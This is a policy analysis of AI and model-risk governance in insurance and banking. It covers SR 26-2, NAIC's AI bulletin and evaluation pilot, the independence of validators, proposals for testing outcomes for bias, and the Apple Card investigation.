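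NAMIC's shared audit would save money and help small insurers. It can't replace all of an insurer's own testing, because a model that works for one insurer's policyholders may fail for another's. Another possibility is to regulate the vendors directly. Insurance Business' *TPA governance risk hides in vendors' AI control, requires carrier strategy* reported that the NAIC was expected to produce a model law on third-party data and models later in 2026, possibly with licenses for vendors.

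### The banks' guidance changes

On April 17, 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), was a joint product of the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It is much shorter and asks for less:

| | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Supervisors expected banks to follow it | Supervisors will not criticize a bank for non-compliance |
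| Banks | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates | Complex quantitative methods, excluding generative and agentic AI |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone new to the model | "Adequate" |

Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The revised guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, and reviewers still need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. But the agencies now write that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, given what SR 11-7 had already said about independence.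 The section on documentation has shrunk to two sentences and no longer mentions readers who don't know the model.

SR 11-7 had never bound most insurers. PwC's *The future of insurance model risk management* (2026) explains that they copied its inventories and validations anyway, often on fixed schedules that wore people out. PwC, which advises insurers on such programs, recommends focusing on particular uses of a model. For example, an insurer may use one catastrophe model to set prices, plan capital and decide how much reinsurance to buy. Just before it renews its reinsurance, it should first check how well the model supports that decision.

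The new guidance has a mixed effect on Habayeb's argument. It supports his case for proportionality better than the old guidance did, and it keeps the principle that banks should validate vendors' models. It gives less support to a separate second-line department, because a bank can now argue that the rigor of a review matters more than the reviewers' place in the organization chart. The demand for records that outsiders can follow no longer has a banking precedent and has to rest on auditing. His account of how vendors came to accept governance is also a weaker prediction, since banks now have less reason to insist on it. The underlying reason for independent review is unaffected, because developers still have a stake in their own models. But the agencies said they were drawing on fifteen years of supervision and industry feedback, so anyone who used SR 11-7 as evidence of what works has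 to take their revision seriously too.

Generative and agentic AI is the larger gap. Two months before the change, Sharma (2026), a model-risk manager at Citigroup, argued in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* for revising the old guidance to cover agents. He pointed out that periodic validation assumes a model stays much the same between reviews, while an agent's behavior can change without anyone formally rebuilding it. He proposed adding continuous monitoring and warned that abandoning SR 11-7 could leave a regulatory vacuum. The agencies instead left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to work out suitable controls through their own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including both kinds.

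Monitaur's *Governing generative and agentic AI under SR 26-2* tells banks to turn to NIST's framework and the European Union's AI Act, and offers the company's own library of controls to satisfy both. This is reasonable practical advice, but it can't restore the authority SR 11-7 had. NIST's framework is voluntary, as Monitaur acknowledges, and the AI Act matters only to banks with European business. Monitaur also writes that SR 26-2 "requires" effective challenge, although the guidance expressly sets no requirements, and predicts without evidence that examiners will expect banks to have applied NIST's framework and the AI Act.

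### Who counts as independent

Monitaur's texts use "independent" for an insurer's own validators and internal auditors, and also for outside auditors who work for another firm. If a validator in the insurer's second line tests an underwriting model and finds that it overcharges older applicants, internal audit, the third line, would not normally repeat the test. It would check whether the validator was competent and free to report the problem, whether the test took place on time, and whether management acted on the finding. Under SR 11-7, internal auditors who had done some of the validation could not assess the whole model-risk management framework.

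A consultant who validates a model to a scope set by the insurer, and reports only to the insurer, is doing second-line work under contract, not an outside audit. The white paper had relied on auditors for objectivity, but by 2023 Habayeb and Clark were relying mainly on the second line, whose members are the developers' colleagues even if they report to someone else. Second-line review can find errors early, but it gives a policyholder or a regulator less reason to trust the result than an outside opinion would.

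Monitaur's own position has also changed. In the white paper, its Assure product produced reports for a third party to audit. Its newer FlightSim service does what the company calls independent testing. It tests a generative or agentic system from outside with invented scenarios, gives a letter grade for each governance principle, and recommends whether the system is fit for purpose.

FlightSim is independent of the developers if Monitaur had no part in building the system. Insurers that lack specialists may get a better test from Monitaur than they could run themselves. But Monitaur also sells the controls, the software that stores the evidence, and advice on using both, so a poor grade for a program built on those products would reflect badly on Monitaur. According to the 2023 letter, its customers include AI vendors as well as insurers, so it could end up grading one customer's product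 for another. Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they examine, which is one reason US law bars a listed company's auditor from keeping its books or designing its financial information systems. But auditors work to standards that someone else sets, whereas Monitaur bases FlightSim's grades on its own reading of several frameworks.

Monitaur can therefore reasonably act as an outside validator of a system it neither built nor governs, provided it discloses any business with the vendor. Someone at the insurer would still need to understand the resulting scorecard and have the authority to act on it, including by stopping a launch. If a governance program runs on Monitaur's software, a different party has to do the independent review, and it should test the software's records and a sample of its grades along with the insurer's models.

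## What an audit of the process shows about fair treatment

An insurer could log every decision, pay a second line to look for faults, and still treat some customers unfairly. Whether an audit would catch this depends on what the auditor can measure the insurer against. Financial auditors have a good deal to rely on that reviewers of models mostly lack:

| Part of the audit | Company accounts | Insurers' models |
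|---|---|---|
| Standard | Detailed accounting rules | Laws against unfair discrimination, with no agreed test |
| Threshold | Errors big enough to affect an investor's decision | Whatever the regulator or the insurer chooses |
| Auditor | A licensed accountant, from a firm that the PCAOB inspects if the client is listed | Anyone the insurer considers competent |
| Payment | By the audited company, with legal limits on what else the auditor can sell it | By the insurer or vendor, usually without such limits |
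| Opinion | Whether the accounts are fair under the accounting rules | Whatever the reviewer and client agree on |

The lack of a standard for testing models matters most. NAIC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), the final version of the bulletin that Habayeb and Clark commented on, reminds insurers that the law forbids decisions that are "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory". An auditor needs a method and a cut-off to test a model against those words, and NAIC supplies neither. It lets insurers rely on NIST's framework, which organizes risk management but sets no score at which a model fails.

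Regulators have begun to work on the threshold. The draft questionnaire in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) borrows its idea of materiality from financial examinations. A regulator can set the threshold or accept the insurer's own, with an explanation. But money is a poor measure of unfairness. If an insurer with $1 billion in premiums overcharges 10,000 older drivers by $40 each, the total is 0.04% of its premiums, too little to matter in accounting terms. The draft partly deals with this by counting models with a "direct consumer impact" separately from those with a material financial impact.

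The final bulletin mentions reports by "qualified auditing entities" without defining who qualifies. Actuaries come closest, since they have professional credentials and a standard of practice on modeling. Habayeb and Clark took the definition of "model" they proposed to NAIC from that standard.

A company can get a clean audit opinion in a year when it loses money or cheats its customers, provided its accounts report its position properly. The equivalent for a model would be an opinion that the insurer followed its controls and kept complete records. That would be useful, but a customer could easily mistake it for an opinion that the model is fair.

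Financial auditors must also test the significant amounts in a company's accounts, even when its controls seem to work well. If Monitaur's comparison holds, reviewers of a model should test its results too.

### The case for testing outcomes

Birny Birnbaum, an economist and former Texas insurance regulator, made much the same argument without referring to accounting. He directs the Center for Economic Justice, a nonprofit that represents low-income and minority consumers. In the 2023 comments that NAIC published alongside Habayeb and Clark's letter, he called governance procedures and documentation "necessary and important, but not sufficient". He wanted regulators to require tests of how consumers are affected and to let insurers organize their governance as they liked.

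Birnbaum accepted that regulators have to look at procedures when they assess cybersecurity or the risk of insolvency, because breaches and insolvencies are rare. Insurers' AI systems, by contrast, produce huge numbers of results every year, and every insurer can report whether an application led to a policy, what the premium was, and whether it paid a claim. Birnbaum also pointed out that regulators measure insurers' capital with a common formula instead of reviewing each company's procedures for deciding how much capital it needs. He doubted that state examiners had the staff or skills to assess a different governance program at every insurer.

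He proposed an actual test. An insurer would first fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each input contributes to a result:

y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + e

Here *y* is the result, such as the premium, the *X*s are inputs such as age and postcode, the *b*s are their weights, and *e* is whatever the inputs leave unexplained. The insurer would then add a variable *C* for a protected characteristic such as race and fit the formula again:

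y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + b₄C + e

If an input lost 75% or more of its predictive power, Birnbaum would treat it as a proxy for race and ban it. Suppose postcode has a weight of 0.40 in the first formula. If its weight falls to 0.08 in the second, it has lost 80% and would be banned. If the weight falls only to 0.30, postcode would still be allowed.

Birnbaum treated disparate impact differently. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that predicts risk properly still affects one group more than another. He would not ban it outright, but he would require an insurer to remove at least 80% of the disparity if it could do so while losing no more than 10% of the model's predictive power.

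Birnbaum didn't say how he derived these percentages. Most insurers don't ask customers their race, so they would have to infer it from names and addresses, and would misclassify some people. Still, he proposed a standard and a threshold, which the comparison with auditing lacks, and regulators could debate and change his numbers.

New York's Department of Financial Services asked the NAIC for guidance on testing outputs too, but wanted insurers to use several measures together. One was the adverse impact ratio, which compares how often two groups get a favorable result. If a gap appeared, the insurer would have to show a legitimate reason for it, look for a less discriminatory method that met its business needs, and adopt that method if it found one.

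Habayeb and Clark were closer to this position than their emphasis on governance might suggest. They wrote that insurance regulators had not settled what counts as fair or unfair, but that statistical tests for bias should still be "a consistent expectation", like other checks on data and models. They also thought insurers could do useful tests despite missing some information about customers. They didn't propose a particular test, a failing score or regular reports to regulators, so an insurer could meet their expectation by finding a large disparity and filing the result away.

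The mutual insurers' association NAMIC warned that testing for bias would be "difficult, imprecise and creates liability risks for insurers". The liability concern is understandable, because an insurer that finds a gap has produced evidence that a plaintiff could use. But the same concern will sometimes lead insurers to avoid testing if it is optional, which is a reason to require it.

### When approval rates are 60% and 45%

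Suppose a life insurer's model decides 2,000 applications, 1,000 each from groups A and B. The insurer has a transaction record for every application, and replaying each record reproduces the original decision. The model approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, so the adverse impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. US agencies that enforce employment discrimination law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though this rule of thumb isn't insurance law.

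Very different models can produce this ratio. Here the insurer sorts applicants into two risk bands:

| | Approved, low-risk | Approved, high-risk | Approved, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different mix: group A | 480 of 600 | 120 of 400 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Different mix: group B | 240 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 450 of 1,000 |
| Different treatment: group A | 400 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Different treatment: group B | 325 of 500 | 125 of 500 | 450 of 1,000 |

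When the groups differ only in their mix of risks, the model approves 80% of low-risk and 30% of high-risk applicants in both groups. The whole gap in approval rates arises because a larger share of group B is in the high-risk band. When the model treats the groups differently, it approves a smaller share of group B in each band, even though both groups have the same mix of risks. Some other input, perhaps postcode, must be lowering their chances.

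A reviewer can tell these situations apart from the records, but not from the ratio alone. The reviewer could also run experiments, for example by giving every applicant the same postcode and rerunning all 2,000 cases to see how much of the gap remains. An insurer without records could do none of this, so Birnbaum's tests depend on much of what Habayeb wants insurers to keep.

But the log won't normally include the applicant's race, and nobody can calculate the 0.75 without it. The log also leaves out people who never applied. Birnbaum was especially concerned about marketing models, which can keep a group away from a product before any underwriting model scores its members.

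Even with race added, the records can't show whether the gap is acceptable, and a replay that reproduces the original decisions doesn't justify it. If the gap arises because the groups have a different mix of risk bands, someone has to check that the bands reflect real differences in claims, but the insurer has no claims from the people it turned down. If the bands do predict claims, a regulator still has to decide whether an accurate model with this effect is lawful and whether the insurer should have looked for an alternative. The insurer has more to explain if applicants with apparently similar risks got different results.

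### The Apple Card

*The Need for Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Habayeb, 2021), an article for insurers, opens with a dispute over the Apple Card, which Habayeb uses as a warning about models that nobody can audit. Apple launched the card with Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders said he had also received much better terms than his wife. According to Habayeb, neither company could explain the differences because "their systems were not auditable", and neither had a plan for answering charges of proxy discrimination.

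The findings in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), published nine months before his article, don't fit this explanation. The report describes a regression analysis of decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact, and concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decisions on the people who had complained to the department, and the bank identified the factors in every case, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for instance because only one was named on the mortgage.

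So the decisions were auditable, at least by a regulator that could demand several thousand pages of records. Habayeb doesn't mention the investigation.

His view of the companies' response was better supported. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's case, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal their limits. The department thought the bank "seemed unprepared" for results that might surprise applicants. Within days of the complaints, Goldman Sachs reviewed the two couples' files, raised both women's limits to match their husbands', and dropped the waiting period. The law required lenders to give reasons only when they refused credit, not when they offered a low limit. More detailed logs would not have helped these customers much unless the bank had also shared its reasons.

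The finding on discrimination is also limited to whether the bank treated similar applicants differently, because the department compared people with equivalent credit characteristics. It did not conclude that women received the same credit limits as men overall. It also cautioned that income, assets and credit history "often reflect the nation's long history of racial and gender discrimination". A lender can therefore pass this test and still have a gap between groups because their mix of credit characteristics differs.

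The case supports Habayeb's broader argument, though not in the way he told it. The department could test the accusation because the bank had data on hundreds of thousands of decisions. The department needed both the bank's policies and a statistical analysis of outcomes to reach its answer.

### What NAIC adopted in December 2023

NAIC's bulletin is a model text that each state can choose to issue. The final version is firmer than the draft in one important respect, since it "expects" insurers to have a written AI program where the draft had only encouraged one. Habayeb and Clark got some of what they wanted:

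| Habayeb and Clark's request | Final bulletin |
|---|---|
| Keep the wording that covers AI which only informs or supports a decision | Kept |
| Look for "performance issues" and "outliers" as well as errors | Added, in the same words |
| Name the stages of the model lifecycle, using CRISP-DM | Stages named, but from design to retirement, following another commenter's list |
| Make statistical tests for bias a consistent expectation | Testing "encouraged" |
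| Keep the definition of "bias" | Definition gone, word kept |
| Prefer an independent second line to committees | Committees still suggested, alongside independent "lines of defense" |
| Keep records that a competent outsider can follow | "Data and record retention", with no level of detail |
| Cut or simplify the section on vendors | Section kept, with audit rights "where appropriate and available" |

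The matching words suggest that NAIC read the letter closely, but they don't prove that the letter caused the change. The regulators did less than Habayeb and Clark had asked on independent review and usable records, the two points most central to machine learning assurance. The bulletin does list reproducibility and traceability among the things insurers should assess, "where appropriate".

The argument over "bias" went on until the day of the vote. The draft had defined it as differential treatment that favors or disfavors a person or group. Habayeb and Clark liked this as a technical definition. NAMIC objected that insurers routinely treat people differently, since they charge riskier customers more, and that the law forbids only *unfair* discrimination. Birnbaum, who disagreed with the industry about nearly everything else, also preferred the established legal terms. *Regulators adopt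 AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* (Hilton, 2023) reported last-minute wrangling at the meeting in Orlando. *NAIC Executive Committee Adopts AI Bulletin Leaving 'Bias' in Text* (ProgramBusiness, 2023) reported that trade groups still complained that the word did not meet the legal standard their industry used. The result satisfies nobody very well, because insurers now have to address "bias analysis and minimization" without a definition of bias.

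### The evaluation tool

Regulators then needed a way to find out what insurers were doing. Since March 2026, 12 states, including California, Florida and Connecticut, have been trying out a questionnaire that NAIC now calls the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Some states have used it in examinations they had already planned, others as a separate inquiry. The August draft has four parts:

- Exhibit A asks how many AI systems the insurer uses in each area, such as underwriting or claims, and how many of the models directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact. Regulators can also request an inventory with the insurer's own risk rating for each model, before any controls.
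- Exhibit B covers the governance program. It asks who validates the models, whether those people are independent of the developers, how the insurer tests vendors' systems, and whether it cut staff when it introduced AI.
- Exhibit C deals with high-risk models.
- Exhibit D deals with the data that models use.

Regulators can leave out whatever they don't need, and the draft states that its questions about governance create no new requirements. An insurer can suggest sending its existing inventory instead of completing Exhibit A, and can point to answers it has already given another state. This should ease some of Habayeb's concern about the effort, although he complained mainly about the questions on data.

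The inventory and the questions about independent validation are close to what Monitaur has been telling insurers to prepare. But Exhibit A covers the number of models, not their approval or refusal rates for different groups. An insurer that approved 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another could complete it accurately without revealing the gap.

Some objections that trade groups raised in 2023 also apply to the tool. The InsurTech Coalition wanted regulators to find a problem with an insurer's practices before using their examination powers on its AI. That would spare well-run companies some trouble, but customers rarely know how an insurer treated other people. The Apple Card complaints came from spouses who could compare their credit limits, while a person refused life insurance has no such comparison.

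NAMIC had argued that the bulletin was too broad because it included predictive models, which regulators already had rules for. But Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* later reported that regulators were broadening the pilot amid concerns about AI from within the AI industry. The August draft counts generalized linear models, a long-established statistical method for setting premiums, as machine learning and warns that they can also discriminate unfairly. This is sensible, since the harm to a customer doesn't depend on how new the method is.

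Written answers may also give too flattering a picture. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August that two companies can have the same policy but govern their AI very differently in practice. He wanted to see examples of a person challenging or stopping a model's result, and he considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never led to changes. When he asked insurers about governance, their most consistent answer was that a human was "in the loop". Most of these answers came in conversation, and he had seen little documentation. That lack of documentation supports Habayeb's demand for records, but Imsirovic would judge insurers by whether anyone acted on them.

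NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment in the autumn and a vote on a seventh version at its fall national meeting, but it is unclear whether the vote took place. Individual states can go further in the meantime. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported on December 4 that the state also wants insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI. Ongoing testing would demand more than the bulletin's encouragement, but it would answer Birnbaum's objection only if insurers had to compare results for different groups of customers.
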